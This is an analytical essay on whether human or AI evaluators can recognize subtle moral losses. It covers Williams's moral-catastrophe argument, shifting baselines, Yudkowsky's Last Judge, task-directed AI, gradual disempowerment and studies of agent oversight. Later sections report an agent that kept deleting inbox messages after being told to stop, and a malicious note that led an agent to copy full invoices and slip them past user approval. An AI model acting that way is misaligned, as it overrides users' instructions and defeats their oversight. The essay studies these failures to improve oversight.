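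John Danaher examined this argument in *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (2019), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. He sees the claim that the present resembles the past as its most vulnerable premise, though he thinks it would be arrogant to claim that we now have complete moral knowledge.

We judge past societies by our own values, so we would find fault with them even if values had only changed and not improved. But when people in two eras disagree about slavery, at least one side is wrong even though both have the relevant facts, so well-informed evaluators can miss an enormous wrong. This is weaker evidence that today's evaluators still make errors of that size, because past reforms may have removed most of them.

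Williams assumes that moral facts exist and that a whole society can be mistaken about them. One objection in the discussion of a later forum post, also called *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, is that there is "no one true reference frame" for judging an era. On that view, someone who approved of slavery in 1800 may have missed nothing by the standards of the time, and the number of misses depends on whose standards the scorer uses.

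Williams also compares two imaginary anti-Semites who advocate genocide. One believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy against civilization, and the other believes genocide is a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. Williams sees little difference in guilt, since both support the same catastrophe. But the difference in their beliefs matters to anyone who hopes to prevent it, because the truth about the supposed conspiracy might change the first man's mind, while no description of the facts would correct the second man's idea of justice.

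### Fifteen ways to be wrong

Williams's second argument, the disjunctive one, doesn't depend on history. He asks readers to imagine that all their favorite political causes have triumphed. Their society could still be wrong about prisons, broken marriage vows, aid to the poor, or what it owes to future generations. He counts an error as catastrophic if it is about as bad as seriously victimizing a million people a year.

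A society can also err in opposite directions on the same question. If human fetuses have the same right to life as adults, Americans have tolerated about a million murders a year for decades. If the wrongness of killing depends on consciousness, and a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, then killing 100 million pigs a year is about as bad as killing a million people. And if neither fetuses nor animals matter, the culture has wrongly taught about a million women a year to accept the burdens of an accidental pregnancy. (This last case is less convincing, because many of those women presumably wanted the child.)

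Suppose there are n possible errors and each has a probability p. If they are independent, the chance of making at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If there are 15 possible independent errors, each with a 5% chance of occurring, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, so the chance of making at least one is 54%. A person can therefore be 95% confident in each of 15 practices and still expect at least one to be catastrophically wrong.

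The errors are probably not independent. The table shows how much this matters if each still has a probability of 5%.

| How the 15 errors are related | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Independent | 54% |
| Seven pairs of opposites that can't both occur, and one single error | 55% |
| No two can occur together | 75% |
| A 50% chance that moral catastrophes are impossible | 40% |
| All occur or none does | 5% |

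Williams calls his estimate conservative partly because some errors exclude each other. For example, a society can't punish the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. He is right, but pairing such errors raises the total by only about one percentage point.

The chance that at least one of the 15 errors is real is lower if they all depend on a common assumption. For example, none of them is real if there are no moral facts. Someone who gives that view a 50% chance, and still gives each error a 5% chance overall, must give each a 10% chance if there are moral facts. The chance of at least one error is then half of 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 40%, which is lower than the 54% for independent errors but still substantial.

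The result depends more on the 5% figure than on the assumption that the errors are independent. If each of 15 independent errors has a 1% probability, the chance of at least one is only 14%, and it takes 69 to pass 50%. Williams believes that a full list would have far more than 15 errors and that some are much more likely than 5%. Nobody has a good way to measure these probabilities, so the argument is better as a warning against confidence than as an estimate.

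Some moral errors may be ones that nobody has thought of. Williams imagines that the two halves of a normal brain might each have a separate consciousness, with one half giving orders to the other. America would then contain about 300 million slaves whom nobody has ever tried to help. This is far-fetched, but even if it were true, an evaluator who read that everyone in a future had a healthy, normal brain would not object.

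### Who recognized slavery as wrong

Slavery caused death and agony on an enormous scale, the usual signs of a gross catastrophe. Its defenders knew about the whippings and the separated families but gave them little weight because of who the victims were. An evaluator can likewise look for suffering, find it, and still approve the outcome, because whether a catastrophe is obvious depends partly on whose suffering the evaluator counts.

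One could object that many people did recognize the wrong. Enslaved people ran away and revolted, and a group of Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery in 1688. Williams himself allows that some wrongdoers saw the contradictions in their values and carried on out of self-interest. In 1860, enslaved people made up about 57% of South Carolina's population. A fair vote among all residents would presumably have abolished slavery, but the state let only white men vote.

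This is a good reply to the claim that people in the past were unable to see what was wrong. The recognition asymmetry may have held for the slaves but not for their owners, who had the power to approve or reject the system. Choosing evaluators from everyone an outcome affects would therefore prevent some of the worst misses.

Voting would not prevent every catastrophe or loss of value, because some of those harmed, such as pigs and people who don't exist yet, cannot vote. In a future that lacks some important ingredient of value, there may be no victim who knows that anything is wrong.

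Dissenters are also hard to use as a warning, because nearly every practice has some. On most of Williams's questions, they object from both sides. Some think prisons are far too harsh and others far too lenient, so a panel that gave every dissenter a veto would approve nothing. A large and varied panel might well include someone who recognizes the catastrophe, but the other members would have to work out which of the many objectors was right.

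### Baselines that move

An evaluator's standards can also change while a loss is happening. In 1995, the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described this problem among his colleagues and called it "shifting baseline syndrome." Each generation of scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured the decline from there. A huge decline over several generations could therefore look like a series of modest ones.

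Fishermen do something similar. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73% of the older fishermen who used beach nets recognized that people had overfished a certain shark. Beginners believed the shark was naturally rare there. Some fish that people once ignored or used only as bait had become the main catch.

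*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) reviewed 73 studies that compared how people of different ages saw changes in the environment. In 55 of the 64 measures that pointed clearly in one direction, older people had higher baselines, meaning they remembered a richer environment or perceived more decline. The pattern appeared in 22 of 23 measures of depleted natural resources, such as fish, and in 24 of 31 measures concerning climate.

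These counts don't reflect the size of each difference or whether it was statistically significant. The studies averaged only 2 out of 5 for quality, and Soga and Gaston suspect that fisheries researchers may not have published some studies that found no effect. Older people may also idealize their youth. Still, the direction of the differences is highly consistent across 30 countries.

Baselines can shift within a few years, too. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analyzed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States. They counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week, and compared that week's temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. People commented more when cold weather was unusually cold, or when hot, humid weather was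 unusually hot. But when a county had the same unusual cold for more than five years in a row, the extra comments disappeared. Residents seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

People might have stopped commenting because the temperatures no longer bothered them. To check, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Unusual temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years. People continued to feel worse but no longer mentioned the cause. An evaluator who looked for complaints about the weather would conclude that the problem had gone away.

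The study is limited because people might stop mentioning something that is no longer new, even if they still think it is abnormal. It also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues note that people may be slower to accept floods, wildfires and other acute disasters as normal. That fits the contrast between gross catastrophes and gradual losses.

People who judge change against a moving baseline can miss a large loss. Suppose they compare the present with five years ago and object only to losses of more than 10%. If the amount of friendship in their society falls by 2% a year, they will always see a loss of 9.6% and never object, even though 87% of it will be gone after a century.

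A permanent record of the starting point would help people notice a gradual loss, as it would in Parfit's sequence from Mozart to muzak, but they would have to care about the record. Someone who has grown up with few friends may read about a time when people had more friends and think only that they must have had a lot of free time.

### Wanting only what is available

Sometimes people's desires also change. In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes he can't reach and decides they are too green. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable to criticize the idea that a good society is one that satisfies people's wants. If only wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he can't have them. Elster calls such wants adaptive preferences.

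Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum raised the same problem about poverty and oppression. People with few opportunities may learn to want little and then report that they are satisfied. Sen and Nussbaum therefore prefer to ask what people can do and be, for instance whether they can get an education or take part in politics. An evaluator who asked this would catch some losses that a happiness survey would miss.

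Ignoring adapted preferences completely would be a mistake, and Breakey reports in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators want to do so. An injured athlete who becomes a coach and grows to love it has adapted to a loss, but the coach's happiness is surely worth something. Elster's chapter opens with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm that suggests one way to distinguish such cases from the fox's. The fox would have been a good Buddhist if he had seen through his desire, but he deceived himself about the grapes instead.

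Evaluators also have adaptive preferences. Williams mentions Bostrom's estimate that delaying a cure for old age by one year would result in more deaths than there are people in Canada. Yet hardly anyone would reject a proposed future because its inhabitants died at 85. Perhaps a limited life really is better, but people who have never had the option of living longer might believe that even if it were false.

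In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), a world government shapes its citizens so that "they get what they want, and they never want what they can't get", in the words of Mustapha Mond, one of its ten rulers. It grows embryos in bottles and stunts some of them to create lower castes. Recordings played to sleeping children teach each caste to be pleased with its place, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining unhappiness. There are no families, no great art and no free scientific research.

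Unlike Aesop's fox, who once wanted the grapes, the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* never wanted families or Shakespeare, so they have no memory of giving up a desire. An evaluator could question them at length without hearing a complaint more serious than boredom.

In *Brave New World*, John, an outsider who has read Shakespeare, sees what the society is missing and demands the right to be unhappy. His reaction suggests that people who have known both ways of life would be the best evaluators. But Mond has read Shakespeare too, and was a talented physicist before he chose to become a ruler. He can describe everything his society has given up and still thinks stability is worth it, so someone who disagrees with him has to argue about values rather than facts.

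Sotala's suggestion of looking at the transition would work for part of the novel's history. The government first used force, gassing 2,000 lovers of culture at the British Museum. Later it switched to conditioning children, which was slower but more reliable and provoked much less resistance.

Modern readers of the novel also judge its society by the values of their time. In 1932, the routine contraception and casual sex might have shocked a reader as much as the castes did. Many people today would object to the castes but not to the contraception. Both readers reject the society, but the earlier one does so partly for reasons that would also lead them to reject much of the present world.

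### Americans of 1800 look at the year 2000

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky discusses whether programmers should look at the future their AI would bring about before letting it act. He questions the obvious answer, yes, by asking, "should the past have a veto over the future?"

He imagines showing the America of 2000 to the Americans of 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery was gone. Other people would be horrified that the federal government had forced every state to accept one side's opinion on whether Black people were people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. *The Matrix* and the dancers on MTV would also disturb them.

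Yudkowsky expects present-day people to react similarly to the distant future. "Something about humanity's post-Singularity future will horrify us," he writes, meaning the future after AI becomes vastly more intelligent than humans. He considers this guaranteed because that future will be better. For example, people might abandon private property, or everyone might be forced to live as a computer program.

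"Guaranteed" is too strong, since a good future could be much like the present without the wars and diseases. But moral views can change quickly, even without AI. In Gallup polls, approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% of Americans in 1958 to 94% in 2021. A panel in 1958 would have raised a false alarm over something that almost everyone accepted two generations later.

If Yudkowsky is right, then horror at some part of a future is very weak evidence that the future is bad, because people would be horrified by good futures too. What they object to and why would be more informative than the fact that they object.

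The example also shows that misses and false alarms can have the same cause. A belief in white supremacy would make an evaluator approve of slavery and reject interracial marriage. Making this evaluator more suspicious would cause more false alarms about marriage, and making it less suspicious would cause even fewer objections to slavery. If it rejected 80% of good outcomes and only 30% of bad ones, its sensitivity would be about −1.4, and people would do better by acting on the opposite of its verdicts.

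Steiner would say that a good future must make sense to people after enough thought. Someone from 1800 who lived in modern America for twenty years, with Black friends and neighbors, might well come to approve of it. But a reviewer who sees the future only briefly will not have time to change their views in that way.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considers a reviewer called the Last Judge. The programmers would choose a tolerant and broad-minded person to look at the future that their AI predicts it will create. The Judge would then return a single bit, 1 to let the AI go ahead or 0 to shut it down.

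Yudkowsky limits the Judge to a veto because he doesn't want a few people to choose the future for everyone else. He writes, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." After a veto, the programmers could try another way of working out what humanity wants, but he would allow them about three tries in total, which limits their choice to about 1.6 bits of information. He warns against going through sixteen solutions to find a good one, and thinks that anyone who needs more than three tries is incompetent.

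Another reason to limit the number of tries is that each veto gives the programmers another chance to produce something that merely looks good to the Judge. Suppose every design is bad, and the Judge mistakenly approves a bad outcome 10% of the time. The chance that the Judge approves one is 27% with three independent tries and 81% with sixteen.

Yudkowsky was reluctant either to rely on a Last Judge or to do without one. His general safety rule was to trust nothing until it has proved that it works better than you do, so he wouldn't have wanted to start the AI until it was significantly better than its programmers at checking whether such an AI works. He thought, without being sure, that a finished theory of safe AI would show whether a Last Judge was also necessary. He added that a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely.

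He illustrates the danger of a veto by imagining al-Qaeda terrorists who build an AI to carry out humanity's wishes and expect it to spread Islam. If they looked ahead and discovered that everyone would become an atheist, they would be tempted to interfere. He would rather they didn't find out. But he can't recommend that for them and then claim the right to look himself, unless he has some reason to think his own values are better.

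Yudkowsky's example of a hard case for the Judge concerns infants. An AI that gave every individual exactly what that individual would want might turn babies into strange, highly intelligent beings that never became human, because the plan for them to grow into people is in their genes and their parents, not in their own minds. The Judge would see grieving parents and also read wise-sounding philosophical arguments that the change was right. Yudkowsky thinks it would be wrong, but admits that he would not get all of them right if he wrote down ten such questions.

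Even a fairly good Judge could wrongly reject a good future if it has to assess many strange features. Suppose a wonderful future has ten strange but harmless features, and the Judge has an independent 10% chance of mistaking each for a disaster. If the Judge vetoes any future that appears to contain a disaster, it has about a 65% chance of rejecting this one.

### What could go wrong with the Judge

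One response is to improve the Judge. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines a version in which an AI works out what a person would think with more knowledge and better judgment, and gives that improved mind the veto. This might remove the prejudices of a particular century. The post accepts that such a veto could be useful, but argues against relying on it as a substitute for working out what the AI should aim for.

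Part of the problem is that the designers have to decide what counts as an improvement. If they have a mistaken idea of what a human mind is, they may use it both to choose the AI's goal and to construct the Judge. In the post's example, they try to extrapolate a man called Steve and accidentally extrapolate something else based on his neurons. The resulting mind fully understands the mistake, but it also knows that it didn't come from a human, so it feels uncomfortable about interfering in human affairs and lets the AI go ahead. The real Steve would be willing to interfere, but he doesn't understand the problem.

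According to the post, requiring the improved Steve to approve of the method that produced him could make things worse, because this requirement selects minds that don't see what is wrong with the method. If the designers used a similar method to choose the AI's goal, the Judge would then miss the flaw it was there to find.

A more ordinary failure is that people switch the Judge off. If it keeps vetoing launches while a rival team is about to release an AI that everyone knows is dangerous, sensible people might decide that the Judge is probably malfunctioning and launch without it. False alarms are therefore dangerous, because after enough of them nobody will believe a correct veto.

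The post also warns about false security. A driver who thinks a seatbelt prevents all injuries would be safer without one. Similarly, designers who trust the Judge to catch their mistakes may spend less time looking for them. This is a reason to treat a veto as one precaution among several, as most drivers treat seatbelts, rather than to remove it.

### Blocking losses and blocking progress

A stricter veto catches more subtle losses but also blocks more moral progress. Suppose an evaluator can barely tell the two apart, with a sensitivity (d′) of 0.5. If it vetoes 20% of good changes, it catches about 37% of subtle losses. To catch 91%, it must veto 80% of good changes.

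Williams worries more about blocking progress. He wants societies to learn about their moral mistakes quickly and to be flexible enough to correct them. His example of what to avoid is the Corwin Amendment, which Congress passed in 1861 to try to prevent the Civil War. If ratified, it would have stopped the federal government from ever abolishing slavery. Williams argues that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have been wrong.

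Danaher replies that a flexible society can also make terrible changes faster. Moral revolutionaries have led countries into disaster, and constitutions that are hard to change exist partly to stop them. He adds that if our moral uncertainty is as great as Williams suggests, trying to speed up moral progress is risky too.

Danaher leans toward keeping a few principles that seem unlikely to change, such as giving priority to reducing suffering, since he thinks we know more about what causes suffering than about what brings joy. A Last Judge who followed this principle would have condemned slavery, as long as the Judge counted the slaves' suffering, and would have had no reason to veto interracial marriage. But the same Judge might well approve the society in *Brave New World*, where hardly anyone suffers.

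Part of the answer is that anything that would lead to lock-in, where nobody can undo a change, should get a much stricter review than a temporary trial of a new way of life, which could be reviewed leniently. Williams similarly recommends laws that expire unless people who have lived under them choose to keep them. This approach helps only if people can still tell, when the trial ends, that they have lost something. Shifting baselines and adaptive preferences make that harder the longer the trial lasts.

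Vetoes could also expire, so that later judges with different values could reconsider, but the world would stay as it was until they did. Yudkowsky writes that if the programmers say no before the AI starts, humanity will be "no worse off than before". But if Williams is right, there would also be victims while humanity waited, perhaps a million a year. For example, a Judge in 1800 who vetoed the America of 2000 would have left nearly 900,000 people in slavery.

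## Whether limited tasks need only the recognition of gross catastrophes

The Last Judge has to approve or reject humanity's whole future in a single decision. The user of a task-directed AI, which carries out limited tasks and has no open-ended goals, has a much easier job and might only need to check, for example, that a plan for curing a disease won't kill the patients. If the AI cures the disease and then stops, later people can still decide what kind of future they want, so an evaluator who recognizes only gross catastrophes may be good enough.

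In the discussion below Arbital's entry on task-directed AI, Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI wouldn't try to forecast the next million years, because "that part is up to the humans". Christiano disagreed with him about how to build a safe AI, but he also thought that an AI could avoid the worst outcomes without fully understanding human values. He imagined an AI that follows the instructions it predicts a person would give. It doesn't need a subtle grasp of values to predict that the person won't order their own death. Smaller mistakes might lead the AI, for a while, to do things people don't quite want, which he called "maybe regrettable" but much like any other error.

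### What the limits do about subtle losses

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives the example of an AI asked to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should not fill the universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything in sight in case some of it is a car, or run over people who get in the way. The Arbital entries, which date from 2015 to 2017, suggest several ways to limit such an AI.

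Limiting the scope of a task limits the possible damage. The AI can finish the job with bounded effort in a bounded region of space and time, and it gains nothing by continuing once the cars are pink. This is likely to make any subtle loss smaller, but it doesn't make the loss easier to notice.

Letting the AI ask questions can reveal a loss if the AI recognizes that its instructions are ambiguous. In one of Arbital's examples, every photograph of a camouflaged tank shows a sunny day, and every photograph of an empty forest shows a cloudy one. The AI should ask whether the user wants it to find tanks or sunshine. It would have no reason to ask about a loss that it didn't connect with the task.

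Mild optimization means that the AI does the job well enough and then stops trying to improve the result. This makes the AI less likely to find a plan that fools the user, as does taking the first acceptable plan instead of the highest-scoring one. Mild optimization doesn't help with losses that ordinary plans cause.

A conservative AI stays close to examples people have already approved. If it has seen 20 good burritos, it cooks a similar one instead of building one with nanotechnology. This can preserve an ingredient that nobody has named, as long as the approved examples contain it. But the most valuable tasks may have no close precedents.

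Arbital's *Low impact* describes an AI that tries to prevent disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects of every kind. Of the limits, this one probably protects best against subtle losses, because nobody has to list what matters. An AI that checks with its users before making any large change would ask before it ended most friendships, even if nobody had told it that friendship was valuable. Yudkowsky accepted that it would also ask about many harmless changes.

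However, someone has to decide how to measure the size of a change. A badly designed AI might freeze everything around it, or alter people's brains so that they don't notice their cars are pink. A rule against large changes also allows any number of small ones.

The remaining safeguard is for the user to question the AI about its plan until satisfied. Arbital notes that the AI would first need a rough idea of which "post-task worlds" its user finds acceptable. The user still has to think of the right questions, so this safeguard depends on the ability that is in doubt.

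Christiano would have preferred to teach an AI about side effects through people's judgments. People would reject plans with huge side effects, and the AI would learn to avoid such plans. That should work for side effects people notice. If they regularly approve plans without noticing what they would lose, the AI will learn that those plans are fine.

### The defence in premises

The argument for limited tasks can be set out like this:

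1. Each task has bounded effects.
2. People can reverse those effects.
3. Someone will later notice what was lost and want it back.
4. Small losses don't add up to a large one in the meantime.
5. Therefore, users need to recognize only gross catastrophes.

Arbital's limits on time and effort apply to the AI's work, but the argument holds only if the consequences are limited. Researchers developed the contraceptive pill in a limited project that took a few years, and the pill changed family life across much of the world. Other tasks, such as winning a war, have large side effects however modestly an AI carries them out.

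Reversing an AI's effects is harder than stopping its work. The abort button proposed on Arbital would also switch off any machines the AI had built, but that wouldn't restore what they had already destroyed. Present-day agents also don't always stop when told to. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop.

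People can also lose the power to reverse a change. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Christiano described a world in which people have built a collective system of AIs far more powerful than humans. "Eventually, you're not going to be able to roll back those changes," he said, because almost everyone doing anything in that world would be an AI that didn't want to reverse them.

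The premise that someone will notice later is more plausible. Later people may have better instruments, more honest AI advisers and more time, and they can see how a change turned out. Historians often recognize wrongs that the people involved did not. But people tend to treat the world they grew up in as normal, and they may understand it less well than their grandparents understood theirs. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely dangerous future is one in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

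*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar worry that human control over military systems could decrease so subtly that nobody notices until people have already given up their authority.

### Losing 1% a hundred times

Suppose that each task an AI performs removes 1% of something people value, such as the time they spend with friends, and that nobody notices. After n tasks, the share that remains is

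0.99ⁿ

If each task removes 1% of the remaining value, half is left after 69 tasks and about 37% after 100. A user who objects only when a single task removes more than 5% will approve all 100. To limit the total loss to 5%, the user would have to keep a record of it and stop the AI at the sixth task.

The result assumes that all the tasks damage the same thing. Each of 100 tasks might instead remove 1% of a different valuable thing. The future would then be 99% as good if the values of these things add, but again only 37% as good if they multiply.

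It also assumes that the changes all go in the same direction. If 50 tasks remove 1% and the other 50 add 1%, about 99.5% is left, so people can tolerate many careless mistakes if they are random.

Finally, nobody in the example repairs any of the loss. Suppose instead that after each task people restore a fixed share of what is missing, perhaps because they feel lonely and arrange to see each other more.

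| Share of the gap people restore after each task | Left after 100 tasks | Left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% | 84% |
| 10% | 92% | 92% |

Even a fairly weak response prevents most of the loss, so the danger from small losses depends on whether they tend to go in the same direction and whether people respond to them.

### Why losses might go in the same direction

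Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that AI is more likely to cause a slow catastrophe than a sudden takeover by a malicious system. Machine learning makes it easier to "get what we can measure", so people will pursue measurable goals at the expense of more important ones that are hard to measure. For instance, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and raising the satisfaction people report is easier than helping them live well. At first, improving the measurement also improves what people actually care about. With enough optimization this stops being true, and then every task that improves the measurement may make things slightly worse in the same way.

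In Bostrom's terms, this would be a whimper rather than a bang, and Christiano used the phrase "going out with a whimper" himself. (The other half of his post concerns AI systems that acquire a tendency to seek influence, which could end in a sudden collapse.)

People have always used imperfect measures, though, and have often corrected them. When a school teaches only what is on the test, parents and teachers complain, and sometimes the test changes. Christiano's argument holds only if AI pursues the measurements faster than people can fix them, or weakens the complaints.

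*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how the complaints might weaken. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. The importance of this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a modern society without it.

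If AI does most of the work, institutions depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens because they don't need their taxes. Companies and governments that keep humans in charge would lose out to competitors that don't. This shift can happen even if every AI does exactly what its users ask.

Their mildest scenario is close to a contented world. People stay rich, crime falls and the economy grows quickly, but an increasing share of the growth goes to projects unrelated to what people want. Human culture might flourish while becoming marginal, as they say many Indigenous cultures in North America do today. An evaluator who checked income, health and safety would see steady improvement. Kulveit and colleagues still consider this an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends.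 In their more extreme scenario, people can't afford basic necessities. Almost any evaluator would notice that, but by then there might be no way to change it.

Fixing one system can weaken another. If governments taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would be better off, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. An evaluator who reviewed only the income scheme would probably approve it, with good reason.

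### Would people push back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that scenarios like this leave out half of how societies work. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss worse, but hardly any that would slow it down. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organize and resist. People also respond to predictions. If customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails whether or not it was in trouble. Expecting an AI takeover could likewise provoke political upheaval well before any AI was capable of a takeover.

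Jedlička has a point, since the table shows how much difference a small corrective response makes. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and think it may fail because companies that profit from AI will use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would be strong enough, and doesn't expect it to be peaceful. On that view, gradual losses would turn into open conflict, which is easier to notice but not obviously less harmful.

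Two other papers from 2026 side with Kulveit and colleagues. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* is about institutions that deal with conspicuous problems and neglect less visible ones that matter more. The usual remedy is to manage their attention better. The paper argues that this won't be enough, because institutions that let AI allocate resources will come to see human deliberation as a wasteful delay and remove it.

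*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for the beginnings of disempowerment in how people use chatbots now. An interaction counts as disempowering if it leads someone to a distorted view of reality or to value judgments that aren't really their own. Taking an AI's advice doesn't count by itself. One such conversation does little harm, but if teams of people and AIs work this way and outcompete everyone else, important work could drift away from human values.

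### What people catch when they supervise agents

Someone has to notice that something is wrong before anyone can correct it. Several studies from 2026 measured how well people notice problems when they supervise AI agents, and most of those problems were far simpler than a loss of friendship.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the accumulation example. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and several steps later the agent asks permission to send that file. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

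Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The sensitivities are calculated from the two rejection rates.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 45% | 8% | 1.3 |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.4 |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 1.6 |
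| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 76% | 14% | 1.8 |

The fuller displays seem to have made people better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, not just more suspicious, though the difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved 28% of the requests that were forbidden only because of earlier steps, compared with 18% of those forbidden on their own. A running total helps, but software can easily record where a file came from, whereas nobody keeps a comparable record of how each task affects friendship.

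*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the contrast between gross and subtle losses. In the study, 36 people wrote short programs with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code failed an automatic check, and a comment explained the problem. At other times it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 defects that passed the check. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

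Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. People spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and about 6 minutes on those where they missed it.

Seeing a visible failure didn't help the programmers catch silent defects overall. They caught 39% before a visible failure and 40% after. It may have helped briefly, since they caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, a user who has just stopped a disaster will soon go back to missing quieter problems. These programmers also had a written list of requirements, and no one has such a list for a good future.

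*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of small studies in which omissions caused problems. In one task, a web-browsing agent had to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six users noticed.

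People often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This fits the finding that reviewers do better with specific items to check, although people used the two displays on different tasks. In a later test, an improved version of the list barely changed accuracy but made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. One participant described the difficulty of judging whether the agent's search was complete: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

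Yan's study shows that people may notice an action and still approve it. In it, 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who approved or denied each action individually blocked 60% of these seven. Only 21% let the agent announce publicly that the user was traveling, but 88% let it phone the airport, which nobody had asked it to do. Many of them probably thought the call was helpful, so approving it may not have been a mistake.

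All these participants knew researchers were watching, and everyday users are less careful. Of the 16 people surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to approve its own actions.

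Well-timed checks can make review less of a burden. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared a single check at the end of a task with checks at calculated points along the way. People finished about 14% sooner with the extra checks because they had less work to redo after a mistake. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred the extra checks. Reviewing a long series of tasks at intervals might also limit how much people lose before they notice, but only if the loss is visible at a check.

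The studies only partly support the defence of limited tasks. Users seem to catch most obvious failures, but a catastrophe may depend on a combination of steps that each look harmless, and users can then miss it as easily as a subtle loss of value.

### Tasks that decide who controls the future

The hope expressed on Arbital is that people will use a limited AI for a "pivotal" act, one with a large and lasting effect on humanity's prospects, such as stopping everyone else from building dangerous AI. This is in tension with the claim that limited tasks are too small to settle the future. In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, one contributor doubted that any simple, teachable rule could exclude everything an AI shouldn't do and still allow pivotal acts.

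An AI could stop its rivals in a week, with limited effort and no deaths, and then switch itself off. Whoever gave the order might still control the world's most important technology from then on, so even a bounded task could lead to lock-in.

Christiano asked Yudkowsky whether losing control of one's machines was a much subtler outcome than dying. If it isn't, an evaluator who looks for gross catastrophes should catch it. That seems right for a sudden loss of control to an AI. It is less clear when control passes from many people to a few, because the change may look like good management, and the people who approve it may be the ones who benefit. Arbital calls this moral hazard, and points out that users of a task-directed AI face the temptation for as long as they use it. An evaluator who benefits can recognize what everyone else will lose and still approve the change.

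The danger also builds up over time. If each of 100 large tasks has an independent 1% chance of causing lock-in, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Reviewers therefore need to check not only for death and agony but also whether people could still undo the result in 50 years.

### Postponing irreversible choices

People could put off anything that can't be undone. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from existential risks and then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what kind of future would be best. He and the philosopher William MacAskill call this period the long reflection. Life would go on as usual, and people could still use AI for limited tasks.

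The defence of limited tasks would be strongest under this proposal, because evaluators would only have to recognize gross catastrophes and irreversible choices, which doesn't require a complete account of human values. Some irreversible changes are easy to spot, such as sending out self-replicating spacecraft that nobody can recall, but others may happen without anyone choosing them, such as coming to depend on AI for every important decision.

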